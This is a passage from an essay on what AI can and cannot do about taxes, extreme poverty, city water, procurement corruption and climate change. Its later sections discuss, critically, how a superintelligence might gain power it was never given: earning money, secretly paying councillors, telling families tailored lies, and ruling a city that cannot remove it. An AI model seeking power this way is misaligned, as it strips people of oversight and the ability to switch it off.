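The most promising way around the problem is to create new data. If a government assigned tax rates by lottery, people with high rates would on average be similar to people with low rates, so it would be credible to assume that both groups would respond in the same way to the same rate. An AI system could design such experiments, choose the most informative rates to test, and use the results to adjust the next experiment.

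Researchers have already done this on a small scale. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later version of the investment game in which the AI system started with a random rule. In each round, new players voted and the system used their votes to improve the rule. After about seven rounds, its rule was more popular than strong alternatives designed by people.

A real tax experiment would be much harder, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence:

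- **People may escape the tax.** Those with high rates could hide income or move abroad. The people who remained would no longer be comparable with the others.
- **A small trial can miss the effects of a national tax.** If 1,000 surgeons pay more, hospitals will probably leave salaries alone. If all surgeons pay more, hospitals may have to raise salaries to keep them. In the AI Economist, a tax on the best builder similarly changed what the other workers earned.
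- **People know that a trial will end.** A surgeon might postpone some income until her tax rate falls again, much as the simulated workers shifted income between years. Her behaviour would not show how many students would still choose to become surgeons under a permanent tax.
- **Participants may try to influence the result.** If people expect the government to base its policy on the trial, they could work less for a while to make the tax look harmful, a bit like a factory manager who understates her capacity.

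A government would also need permission to charge similar people different taxes by lottery, which many voters would consider unfair. Zheng and colleagues give such ethical questions as one reason for using simulations.

Better trial designs could reduce some of these difficulties. For example, an AI system might recommend assigning tax rates to whole towns, so that the trial would capture changes in local wages. But there are far fewer towns than taxpayers, so chance differences between them would affect the results more, and people could still move to another town.

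Experiments are more practical for small changes, such as a modest tax credit or a simpler tax form. Few people would move house over these, and a government could see much of the effect within a year or two. AI could make hundreds of such trials cheap to design and analyse. A government might have to wait 20 years to learn how a large tax reform affects people's choice of career. By then, AI could have changed the available careers so much that the results would no longer apply.

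## Extreme poverty: a known remedy that lacks money

Voters disagree much less about whether anyone should have to live on two dollars a day than about how much the rich should pay to people who are merely less rich. The usual definition of extreme poverty has been living on less than $2.15 a day, in 2017 dollars and adjusted for the lower prices in poor countries. About 8% of the world's people were this poor in 2024, down from 41% in 1981. The obvious remedy is to give them money.

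Giving every household in extreme poverty exactly the money it lacks to escape it would cost only 0.08% of what the world produces in a year. But nobody knows how much each household needs. Governments of poor countries rarely know people's incomes, because many people grow their own food or work informally. Surveys of living standards typically cover between one person in 100,000 and one in 10,000. Questioning everyone in the same detail would be very expensive, and people could understate what they had if they knew a payment depended on their answers.

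### Learning whom to pay, and how much

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest cost at which governments could end most extreme poverty using information they can realistically collect. It draws on household surveys from 34 countries, which are home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people. The surveys record what each household consumes and traits that an official could check, such as the number of children, the roof material and the region. The researchers left out income because it is hard to verify, and ethnicity, religion and caste because using them would be controversial.

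The researchers trained a neural network on 60% of the households to model how consumption varies with these traits. They turned the model into a rule that sets a payment for each household, and tested the rule on the other 40%, whose consumption they also knew.

The first step was to choose an objective. The most familiar measure is the poverty rate, the share of people below the poverty line, but a system that minimised it would tend to pay the least poor and give the poorest nothing. With $1.20 a day, a government could lift twelve people from $2.05 to the line at $2.15, or one person from $0.95. The first choice lowers the poverty rate twelve times as much.

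Sahoo and colleagues mainly minimised the poverty gap instead, which is how far people fall short of the line on average:

poverty gap = average of max(0, *c* − *y* − *t*) / *c*

Here *c* is the poverty line, *y* is what a person consumes and *t* is the payment. The gap is zero for anyone above the line. Before any payment, it is 56% for the person on $0.95 and 5% for each person on $2.05.

An extra cent reduces this gap only if the person who gets it is still below the poverty line. So the best rule is to give each cent to the kind of household most likely to still be poor, until all the kinds of household that receive money are equally likely to remain poor.

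Suppose the budget is large enough to bring that chance down to 2%. Among landless families with thatched roofs, 2% live on less than $0.95 per person a day. Under the rule, each person in these families gets $1.20 a day, which brings the other 98% up to the line or above it. Among families with a tin roof and a motorbike, 2% live on less than $2.00, so each person in these families gets $0.15 a day. Teachers' families get nothing if fewer than 2% of them are poor.

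Most of the thatched-roof families live on more than $0.95 and don't need the full $1.20, but officials can't tell which ones need it. The programme therefore costs much more than the poverty gap.

Sahoo and colleagues estimate that cutting extreme poverty in the 34 countries from 13% to 1% would cost $211 billion a year. By extrapolation, they estimate that reaching 1% worldwide would cost $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of world GDP. People spend about eight times as much on alcoholic drinks. The 2025 version of the study covered only 23 countries, which had half of the world's poor, but its global estimate was also about 0.3% of world GDP.

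The $211 billion estimate for the 34 countries is for a modest target. The cost rises to $347 billion with the World Bank's newer poverty line of $3.00 a day in 2021 dollars. Reaching the last 1% of poor people would also be extremely expensive, because the government would have to pay almost everyone to be sure of including them.

Some of the data are old. The Sudan survey dates from 2009 and the Yemen survey from 2014, and both countries have since been through years of war. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, is also hardly neutral about cash, since he is a co-founder and director of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people (according to an 80,000 Hours interview with him). But the team set most of its procedures before analysing the data, so it had little room to pick convenient results.

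### What better targeting is worth

The same study makes it possible to put a price on knowledge. The figures below are for the 34 countries together, and some of them follow from the percentages that Sahoo and colleagues report:

| Programme | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| $2.15 a day for everyone | About $1,110 billion |
| The same smaller payment for everyone in a country | About $370 billion |
| Payments that depend only on where people live | About $306 billion |
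| One payment size, only for households that qualify | About $293 billion |
| Payments that depend on all the household's traits | $211 billion |
| Perfect knowledge of what every household consumes | $52 billion |

Learned targeting costs $900 billion less than paying everyone $2.15. That comparison favours learned targeting, because the universal payment would leave nobody below the line, while the other programmes would leave 1% of people there. Compared with the smaller universal payment, which also aims to leave 1% below the line, learned targeting saves about $160 billion. Perfect knowledge would save roughly another $160 billion.

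A more intelligent system could not get all of this second saving from the same surveys, because two families with the same roof, land and number of children can live on quite different amounts. The system could not tell from those traits which family was poorer.

Cleverer methods have helped only somewhat so far. For decades, governments have estimated how poor a household is from a short list of its possessions and other traits, a method called a proxy means test. At least fifty countries use it, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). When Sahoo and colleagues allowed only one payment size, the proxy means test did about as well as their neural networks, as long as they chose that size using the data. Real programmes often pay about 20% of what poor people already consume, which lifts few of them over the poverty line, however well officials choose the recipients.

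Collecting more information can save far more money than it costs. In Togo, a short questionnaire for every household would cost $16 million more than relying on satellite images, but would save $272 million a year in payments. An AI system might find better questions for such a questionnaire, or useful information in records that nobody has thought of using. Better information would save less in the poorest countries, because most people there are poor and paying everyone costs little more than paying only the poor.

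Even perfect knowledge would leave somebody with a bill of $52 billion a year.

### Finding poor people by phone in Togo

Togo tried machine targeting during the pandemic. In April 2020 its government launched Novissi, an emergency programme that sent money to people's mobile phones. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers* reports that more than half a million people received about $15 a month for three months. The government had no register of poor households and no time to build one, so it began with informal workers around the capital, whom it could identify from the occupations listed in its voter register.

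Many poorer people live in the countryside. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped the government to reach them:

1. Software estimated from satellite images how wealthy each small area was, and the government chose the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest districts.
2. The researchers surveyed thousands of phone users by telephone to estimate how poor they were.
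3. A program learned how poorer people's phone use differed from that of others, using records of calls and other activity.
4. The program then estimated the poverty of every subscriber in the chosen cantons, so that the government could pay the poorest first.

The money was enough for 29% of people in these cantons. The researchers calculated how many of the poorest 29% each possible method would have missed:

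| Method | Share of the poorest who would get nothing |
|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% |
| The poorest occupations | 59% |
| The poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% |
| The poorest cantons | 67% |
| People who spend least on their phones | 68% |
| A lottery | 70% |
| Informal workers, the programme's first rule | 78% |

Machine learning did better than anything else the government could have used at the time, but it still missed more than half of the people it was meant to reach. The true error is uncertain because the researchers couldn't measure consumption by telephone and instead used a proxy means test to judge who was poor. That test accounts for only about half of the differences in consumption. People without access to a phone could not be paid, and the table excludes them.

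In a simulated nationwide programme, for which the researchers had better data, the phone method missed 50% of the poorest. A freshly calibrated proxy means test would have missed only 37%, but it needs a questionnaire for every household. AI was most useful in Togo because it was quick and the usual data did not exist. Its advantage also fades as the model or the phone records age. When either was 18 months old, the share of payments that went to the right people fell by 10% to 14%, which nearly cancelled the gain over choosing by district.

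J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys* describes a randomised trial of cash payments with 49,083 people in the northern region of Savanes. *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces*, by Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, reports that the cash improved recipients' food security and mental health, according to a survey at the end of the trial. Phone records didn't reveal these gains. The paper's 2023 version attributes this to the difficulty of predicting short-term changes among rural people who were all fairly poor to begin with.

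Later tests suggest that Togo was a favourable case. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) compared four countries. The correlation between predicted and measured wealth, which would be 1 for a perfect prediction, was 0.59 in Togo, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire, 0.42 in Malawi and 0.20 in Afghanistan. The Afghan sample came from villages in a single province, and ranking poor villagers is harder than telling a city household from a farming one. For income, the correlation was close to zero wherever the researchers measured it.

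Phone records may do more good as a supplement to survey data. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) describes an earlier Afghan study that combined the two to find households eligible for an anti-poverty programme. Given one eligible and one ineligible household, the combined method would correctly pick the eligible one 78% of the time.

### Who would pay?

More money would have reduced Togo's errors in a way that no algorithm could. With enough to pay every phone user in the 100 cantons, the programme would have missed none of them.

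But aid is shrinking. In April, the OECD (2026) reported that rich countries gave $174.3 billion in official aid in 2025, 23.1% less than in 2024 after inflation. This was the largest fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%. In June, the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) forecast another 6.9% fall this year and more cuts until at least 2028. The poorest countries are losing the most. Direct aid from donor governments to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3% in 2025, and the OECD expects a further fall of 11.6% this year, with some of the deepest cuts in health.

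Governments could not simply convert this aid into cash payments. The $304 billion estimate assumes that existing programmes continue, since ending them could make people poorer. Total aid would therefore have to rise to about $480 billion, almost three times its 2025 level.

This is less daunting as a share of income. Donors gave 0.26% of their national income in aid in 2025, and the payments would cost another 0.47% of the GDP of OECD countries. The total is roughly 0.7%, the United Nations' long-standing target for aid. Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden all gave more than that in 2025.

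Poor countries could pay for some of the programme themselves, but in the 34 countries it would cost 16% of GDP on average. *Shortfall of Domestic Resources to Eradicate Extreme Poverty by 2030* (2024) cites a calculation by Hoy and Sumner that taxing better-off people more and redirecting money from fuel subsidies and armies could end 77% of extreme poverty. Countries with a GDP below about $2,000 per person could not end extreme poverty alone, even with very high taxes.

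Foreign money on this scale could also push up a country's exchange rate, making its exports more expensive. But spending by recipients creates income for their neighbours. Sahoo and colleagues cite an experiment in rural Kenya in which each dollar of cash expanded the local economy by about $2.50.

The main obstacle seems to be unwillingness to spend the money. In early 2026, Banerjee, Duflo and Greenstone polled people in 18 countries, and Sahoo and colleagues reproduce the results. In the rich countries, 73.5% supported giving 0.5% of GDP as aid to governments of poor countries, and 70.7% supported giving it directly to poor people. Their governments had just made record cuts to aid. People can support aid in a poll without giving anything up, and many of these voters probably care more about other issues when they vote. Governments have also chosen to spend money on other things. EconoTimes'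 *SIPRI Estimates a $179 Billion Gap Between Aid Needs and Commitments* (2026) puts world military spending at a record $2.9 trillion, almost ten times the cost of the payments.

The pollsters also asked people in rich countries whether they would personally give 0.5% of their income if everyone else did too and this would end extreme poverty. Almost 60% said yes, so part of the difficulty may be a collective-action problem. AI could help a little by making it cheaper to check that money arrives, which might win over some people who think aid gets wasted, but it could not make anyone else contribute.

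AI could also make donor countries richer. If their economies grew by 5% a year and they kept giving 0.26% of their income, aid would reach $480 billion in today's money after about 21 years. But they might not keep giving the same share. Rich countries gave 0.25% of their income in 2003 and 0.34% in 2024, but fell to 0.26% within a year. Those changes had much more to do with politics than with what the countries could afford.

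### Growth as another way out of poverty

Donors would have to repeat the payments every year, whereas people whose wages rise enough no longer need them. Most of the progress since 1981 has come with economic growth, and optimists about AI put most of their hopes in growth.

Amodei points out that several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year for decades in the late 20th century. Their governments pulled "a few key levers", such as promoting exports and not relying on natural resources, rather than planning everything. Amodei suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match or exceed this record. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions and half from the natural spread of new technology. Mobile phones spread through Africa this way, because people wanted them and companies could profit from selling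 them.

Amodei writes that growth of 20% a year would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000, income per person would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so it would come close to China's level of about $13,000 only at the end of that range. Africa's population is also growing by roughly 2.5% a year, which would reduce the ten-year figure to about $9,700. This would still be a huge improvement, and Amodei stresses that it won't happen by default.

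Other forecasts are far lower. Over ten years, the International Monetary Fund's scenario of high AI adoption adds about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's GDP, whereas Amodei's dream scenario would multiply it by six. RAND, an American research institute, modelled an economy in which AI can replace human workers completely. Growth averaged 3.8 percentage points a year more than with AI that only assists people, and RAND treats this as an upper bound. The economist Chad Jones gives a reason for caution in a set of slides on AI and growth, arguing that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In a poor country that might be the electricity supply or the courts, and brilliant economic advice would do little for a factory that has power for only six hours a day.

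The East Asian precedent is also weaker support for AI ministers than it looks. Economists have studied those policies for decades, and any government can read about them, yet few countries have repeated the success. If the policies are hard to adapt to local conditions, an AI adviser with detailed knowledge of a country's firms and ports could be very valuable. But governments may instead know roughly what to do and gain more from leaving things as they are, which would fit Amodei's worry about corruption. He also asks how governments could come to adopt AI advisers while keeping their right to decide.

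Automation might even prevent poor countries from escaping poverty the way East Asia did. Countries such as South Korea began with low wages, sold simple manufactured goods abroad and invested the earnings in better machines. If robots in rich countries can make shirts more cheaply than people in Ethiopia, low wages are no longer an advantage.

*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, sets out this worry in detail. It starts with Mali, where income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. The Industrial Revolution eventually made both countries richer, but it reached Mali much later.

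Employers in poor countries have less reason to automate. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. It would save an employer money in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but not in Malawi's capital, where the worker costs $2,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest on loans and have less of the banking, law and software work that AI can already do.

In the essay's central scenario, poor countries automate ten years later than rich ones. After 25 years, average income in the developing world is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay. People there still become richer than they are today, but they fall much further behind people in rich countries. Amodei is more hopeful. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said that the benefits of AI are more pronounced in the Global South than anywhere else, according to Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI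 to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026).

The scenario assumes that machines will soon do most physical work almost as well as people. By the essay's own account, its main point matters much less if they don't. In that case, poor countries, which have many young workers, could specialise in physical work for export. For now, AI is much better at office work than physical work, so sewing shirts may remain a way out of poverty for longer than answering calls for foreign companies.

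Growth far below the dream scenario would still make cash payments more affordable. If the 34 countries grew by 10% a year for ten years, and none of the gains reached their poorest people, the cost of the payments would fall from 16% of GDP to about 6%. Many of these countries could then pay for much of the programme themselves, if their voters and governments were willing.

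## City water and public contracts: known solutions that interests block

Even when a government wants to help and has some money, people in its own cities may block the effort. Fukuyama argues that people already know what a good city water system looks like, but cities go without one because several groups have reasons to stop it. He was responding to an engineer from a leading AI company who suggested that AGI would soon provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries.

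### Why sensible people might oppose a new water system

Fukuyama mentions households that don't want higher bills, unionised workers who fear losing their jobs to automation, business owners who don't want the streets torn up, and a finance minister with other priorities. Many cities also have "water mafias", which buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and threaten anyone who interferes.

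People can be well informed about a water project and still have reason to oppose it. Suppose reliable water would be worth $10 a month to a family and would add $4 to its monthly bill. If the city has broken such promises before and the family thinks this one has a 30% chance of being kept, the expected benefit is only $3 a month, less than the increase in the bill. A shopkeeper might go bankrupt while the street is closed, and a minister who raises taxes now may lose office before the water arrives.

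The losers may also care much more than the winners. Suppose new pipes would be worth $20 a year to each of a million households but would cost each of 2,000 tanker owners $5,000 a year. The households would gain $20 million a year and the owners would lose $10 million, so the households could compensate the owners in full and still be $10 million better off. But each owner has 250 times as much at stake as each household, so the owners will hire lawyers and lobby officials, while most households will leave the campaigning to others.

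An AI system could do this arithmetic for a real city and propose the compensation. The owners would still have to trust the city to keep paying after they sold their trucks. If the owners are armed, paying them also rewards extortion and may encourage others to do the same.

Fukuyama concludes that a superintelligent machine might understand all this but would have "no way of overcoming" it. That seems too strong, because he also writes that cities lack an implementation plan, which an intelligent adviser could supply. Some cities have fixed their water supply, so we can look at what they needed.

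### How Phnom Penh did it

In 1993 Cambodia was emerging from decades of war, and the water utility in its capital, Phnom Penh, was bankrupt and corrupt. It became one of the best in Asia:

| | 1993 | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the city served | 40% | Over 90% (2009) |
| Water lost, stolen or never billed | 72% | Less than 6% |
| Connections with a meter | 13% | 100% |
| Service | About 10 hours a day | 24 hours a day |
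| Finances | Tariffs brought in a third of the revenue needed | No state subsidy (2012) |

The coverage figures come from Global Water Partnership's *Sharing the Reform Process*, and the 72% comes from CWR's *Behind Phnom Penh's Water Success Story*. *Phnom Penh Water Story*, a book-length history, describes the old tariffs. *Water Supply in Phnom Penh* (Ek, Vermersch and Vaughan, 2012) reports that the utility had become self-sufficient.

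The order of the steps mattered. According to the World Bank's *Water in Circular Economy and Resilience* (2021), the utility metered its existing customers, built a customer database and repaired the network before making its largest investments in new capacity. Suppose it costs $20 to produce 100 cubic metres of water. To cover that cost, the utility must charge 71 cents per cubic metre if customers pay for only 28 of them, but only 21 cents if they pay for 94. Stopping leaks and theft therefore removed much of the need for an unpopular price rise. The utility had planned to raise tariffs in three steps, but after the increases of 1997 and 2001 it didn't need the third. From 2001, households paid 550 riels (about 14 US cents) for each of the first seven cubic metres a month, and a higher rate beyond that.

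The reform also offered benefits to potential opponents. Poor households could pay for their connection in instalments over 10 to 20 months, and other customers funded a 30% subsidy for them. According to Water Knowledge Hub, staff received incentives for good work. The number of customers grew ninefold in 14 years, so the utility could go from about 22 employees per 1,000 connections to about 4 without mass layoffs.

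A good adviser could have suggested all of this, but somebody also had to enforce it. The new director, an engineer named Ek Sonn Chan, fired corrupt and incompetent staff, "apparently at great personal risk", according to the encyclopedia article *Water supply in Phnom Penh*. Ek later told interviewers that when he went to fit a meter at a general's house, the general put a gun to his head. Ek came back with armed police and cut off the water. He could do this because the government backed him, and in 1996 a decree gave the utility control of its own budget and staff. Foreign grants paid for much of the early work.

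Much of this history comes from people with a stake in it. Ek co-wrote the 2012 paper and, with Das and other colleagues, a longer case study, *Sharing the Reform Process*. The agencies that praise the reform also helped to fund it. Still, a claim that more than a million people have round-the-clock water would be hard to fabricate.

The success has also needed upkeep. Khen, Samaun and Long (2025), who work for the utility, write that its losses have risen again as the city has grown and the pipes have aged. According to PPWSA's *Annual Report 2024*, the utility plans to raise daily capacity from 1 million cubic metres to almost 1.5 million by 2030. Ek says in *Phnom Penh Exemplary Water Utility in Asia* (2024) that water suppliers must be "transparent, independent from political pressures, and accountable". But the prime minister, Hun Sen, who had protected the reform from generals, also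 overruled the utility. A news report collected in Open Development Cambodia's *Urban water and sanitation infrastructure* describes how he ordered it to lower its rates and compensate customers.

### Karachi's tankers

In Karachi, Pakistan's largest city, the pipes deliver only about half the water people need. Many of the roughly 20 million residents buy the rest from tanker trucks at several times the piped price. Some tankers fill up at official hydrants, and others at illegal ones that tap the city's mains. Residents who buy from the illegal hydrants may be paying for water that would otherwise have come out of their taps.

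Perween Rahman ran a project that helped residents of informal settlements build their own sewers. She mapped the illegal hydrants and estimated that their operators took about 40% of the city's supply. Gunmen killed her in March 2013. She had also documented land grabbing, and it remains unclear who ordered the murder. A court convicted several men in 2021, but a higher court overturned the verdicts in 2022.

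Officials have demolished hundreds of illegal hydrants over the years, but many have reappeared. Journalists and researchers have often described payments to police and utility staff, who have good reason to warn the operators or look away. Honest officials also have a reason to hesitate, because some neighbourhoods would have no water if the tankers stopped now. Some reform has continued. In 2019 the World Bank approved a long programme to improve the utility, and a 2023 law gave the utility more independence. But an aqueduct meant to relieve the water shortage is years late, and the tanker trade still thrives on that shortage.

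AI could help find where water is being stolen. If meters show 100 litres entering a stretch of pipe and 70 leaving it, and customers along it pay for 10, the other 20 have leaked or been stolen. But a hydrant with trucks queuing outside is easy to find without AI. In Karachi, the problem is more often that people who know about the theft are afraid or are paid to keep quiet.

Officials in Karachi have also been able to read the main accounts of Phnom Penh's reform for more than a decade. If they lacked only a general method, those accounts should have helped more by now. An AI system could offer a street-by-street plan, for example one that brings piped water to a district before closing its hydrants and hires the tanker drivers to serve areas without pipes. Such a plan might make reform possible where nobody dared to try it. A plan with a smaller price rise and fewer losers also takes less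 political courage, so knowledge can partly replace authority. But such knowledge would not have helped Ek much at the general's door, and Phnom Penh after the war may have had fewer well-organised opponents of reform than Karachi has now.

### Albania's AI minister

If an AI system lacks authority, a government could try giving it some. Albania announced that it would do this in public procurement, the government's buying of goods and services from private companies.

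Procurement invites corruption because a company can offer an inflated price and secretly return part of the money to the official who accepts it. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites figures showing that prosecutors had brought corruption cases against 30 former high officials, and that courts had convicted 10. Using AI in procurement is appealing because a machine cannot benefit from a bribe and has no relatives to favor.

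Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the Albanian government's online services. On September 11, 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), Rama put it in charge of overseeing all public procurement and described it as immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism.

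The appointment had little legal effect. Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The presidential decree did not list Diella among the ministers. It made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister.

Diella has since appeared on a screen in parliament, where opposition members protested, and has won an award in Dubai. An actor, Anila Bisha, is suing for €1 million because she says the government used her face and voice for the minister without her consent. The government rejects the claim. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported in February that Diella was technically still a chatbot, with no public evidence that it made decisions on its own. In May, Brojka wrote that the government seemed to be planning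 to buy a different AI system for procurement, and that its claims about reducing corruption were "not substantiated".

Rama returned to the idea on November 17, 2026, with a new model of centralised purchasing. 24 Orë's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reports that Diella will oversee the process and reduce costs and bureaucracy. A second virtual assistant, Gjoni, should join Diella soon (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). More than a year after Diella's appointment, these were still mainly announcements of what the software would do.

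### Who controls the minister?

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed and runs Diella. *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate* (2026), from The Albanian Mechanism, a newsletter hostile to Rama, says the agency has been under the prime minister's direct control since 2017.

In December 2025 a court placed senior AKSHI officials under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. By August, prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director but not indicted them. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

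According to The Albanian Mechanism, prosecutors believe that officials wrote tender conditions to exclude unwanted bidders and classified some contracts so that companies without a security clearance could not compete. When a businessman complained about several tenders, kidnappers allegedly threatened to shoot him unless he withdrew, and he did. Tirana Times also reports that prosecutors describe violence against competitors.

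If this is true, a machine that scored the bids without bias might have changed nothing. It would have received tender conditions that only one company met and a record showing that the complaint had been withdrawn, and it would have correctly named the favoured company as the winner. To prevent the fraud, the machine would have needed to write the conditions itself, check prices against the market and have somebody investigate the threats. Anyone who wanted to rig a contract would then have a reason to seize each of these powers.

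Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, warns that a system outsiders can't inspect could even make corruption safer for those involved. Someone with access could alter its code or training data to favour certain bidders, and no official would have to sign a suspicious decision. Brojka points out that even without tampering, a system that learns from past contracts may learn to prefer the companies that used to win by bribery. The government says people will be able to audit Diella's decisions, which would help if the auditors don't answer to those who control the system.

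Some other countries have used AI to watch officials instead of replacing them. According to Brojka, Brazil's comptroller uses software called Alice to look for signs of fraud in tenders, and citizens and academics in Spain built an early-warning system for suspicious tenders. In the AKSHI case, prosecutors say the agency sought to buy equipment at several times its market price. Software could flag such a price within seconds if outsiders could see the documents, but an official or a court would still have to act on the warning.

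### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. An AI system may be able to design an excellent water network, but it can't open a valve until somebody connects it to one. They therefore think the main task is to control how much power people give AI systems, for example by limiting their access and auditing what they do. Albania's AI system Diella has had a minister's title but, as far as anyone has shown, hardly any power.

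Others think this distinction would not hold for a superintelligence, because it could acquire power that nobody meant to give it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues this at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the skills he considers include strategy, social manipulation, hacking and making money. On this view, a superintelligence could treat the obstacles on Fukuyama's list as tasks. If it earned enough, it could satisfy the finance minister by paying for the pipes, compensate the shopkeepers, workers and tanker owners, and hire guards. It could also find the arguments most likely to win over each neighbourhood.

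Experience with clever people is some evidence against this. The most intelligent people rarely run their countries, and Fukuyama thinks the success of software, which is easy to scale up, has given people an exaggerated idea of what intelligence can do. But the differences in intelligence among people are small compared with the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and humans decide what happens to chimpanzees. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that humans owe this power mostly to the tools and knowledge they have built up, and that people will have AI tools too. That is a good reply as long as people can understand and control those tools, but it is less reassuring if the tools are the same AI systems whose power is in question.

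Neither side can settle the matter by pointing to today's water systems. But Fukuyama's claim that a superintelligence would have no way to overcome political obstacles is the weaker position, because enough money or a good enough bargain would overcome most of the obstacles he lists. This is not reassuring, because a machine that could get clean water past every objector could probably get other things past them too.

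### Water from a ruler nobody chose

If a superintelligence gained control of Karachi's water and gave everyone a clean supply, many residents would be delighted. A parent whose child keeps falling ill from dirty water might not care who had fixed it. But the residents would also have a ruler they had not chosen and might be unable to remove.

How the machine won control would matter. If it gave residents accurate information and they voted for its plan, this would be ordinary politics with a very good adviser. If it secretly paid councillors, or told each family the lie they were most likely to believe, that would be a kind of coup, even if the water supply improved. Many cases would be harder to judge. For example, the machine might say only true things but choose them for their effect on voters, which human campaigners do all the time, though much less effectively.

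Good results alone can't give a ruler the right to rule, partly because people disagree about which results are good. Residents also need to be able to dismiss the machine, so that they have a remedy if it later cuts off a district to save water for a data centre. The Albanian legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister is accountable to citizens, "something no algorithm can be". Citizens could, however, hold the people behind the algorithm accountable, but only if the law names those people and they can still switch it off.

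Human rulers often fall short of this standard too. Cambodians had little chance of voting Hun Sen out, yet his support helped bring water to Phnom Penh. Someone who welcomes that reform can't consistently reject a machine's help just because nobody elected it. But Hun Sen depended on soldiers and officials who could have refused to obey, and a machine that could do their jobs might not depend on anybody.

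### The same machines on both sides

The opponents of a reform can use AI too, whereas a disease can't, which is one reason why Amodei is less hopeful about democracy and peace than about health. A tanker owner who opposes water reform could use AI to find the least guarded pipe to tap, draft lawsuits against the utility and produce hundreds of letters from worried residents. A corrupt official could ask it for tender conditions that look neutral but fit only one company. Amodei is especially worried that autocrats will use AI for propaganda and surveillance. He thinks the technology won't lead to a good outcome unless people work for one.

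Equal access to AI would still reduce the advantage of the side with more money. Suppose the tanker owners can afford 100 hours of expert help and a residents' association can afford two. If AI gives each side 1,000 more hours, the owners' advantage falls from 50 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1. Cheap AI could therefore help most where one side used to win because it had better lawyers. But the owners would regain their advantage if they could pay for much better systems, and expert advice won't protect the residents from violence.

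Better software will also help investigators find old corruption. Someone who rigs a contract in 2026 also has to deceive the auditors of 2035, who will be able to go through every old tender in an afternoon. The Albanian Mechanism reports that a suspect in the AKSHI case had made about 130 video recordings in his own office. An AI system could search them far faster than a team of detectives. But the prosecutors have the recordings because they had the legal authority to search the premises, and a government that wanted to protect its friends could take that authority away.

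## Climate change: cheaper technology, shared costs and limits to growth

Climate change is a collective-action problem as well as a technical one. A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions pays the whole cost, but all countries share the benefit, including those that did nothing. This differs from a local problem such as a city's water supply, where the city that fixes it keeps most of the benefit.

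Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the world's emissions with what governments have promised. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) covers the latest findings, from October. Emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024. The world will now warm by more than 1.5°C, the limit that governments aimed for in the 2015 Paris Agreement. They could still hold the peak to 1.7–1.8°C and bring the temperature back down by 2100, but they have promised far smaller cuts than this would take:

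| Change from 2025 | Cut needed | Cut promised |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| By 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

If governments keep these promises, the world will warm by about 2.6°C this century, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Under their current policies, it will warm by 2.8°C (Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026)).

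According to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and emissions now rise about half as fast as they did before 2016. But over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

### What AI companies hope to invent

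Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in a New York Times interview in September that the world will use a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years, and that people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Noah Gordon points out in Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) that Huang was vague about whether AI would deliver solar, fission, fusion or hydropower.

Others are more specific. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has wondered whether AI might design a perfect battery. Amodei hopes for cleaner energy, lab-grown meat and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

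Searching for battery materials is a bit like predicting protein shapes, because there are far too many candidates to test by hand. In 2023, DeepMind published predictions of about 380,000 new stable crystals. Two materials scientists who examined a sample found little evidence that the compounds were both new and useful. But testing a battery is much faster than testing a drug. A laboratory that charges and drains a battery four times a day can complete 1,000 cycles in about eight months.

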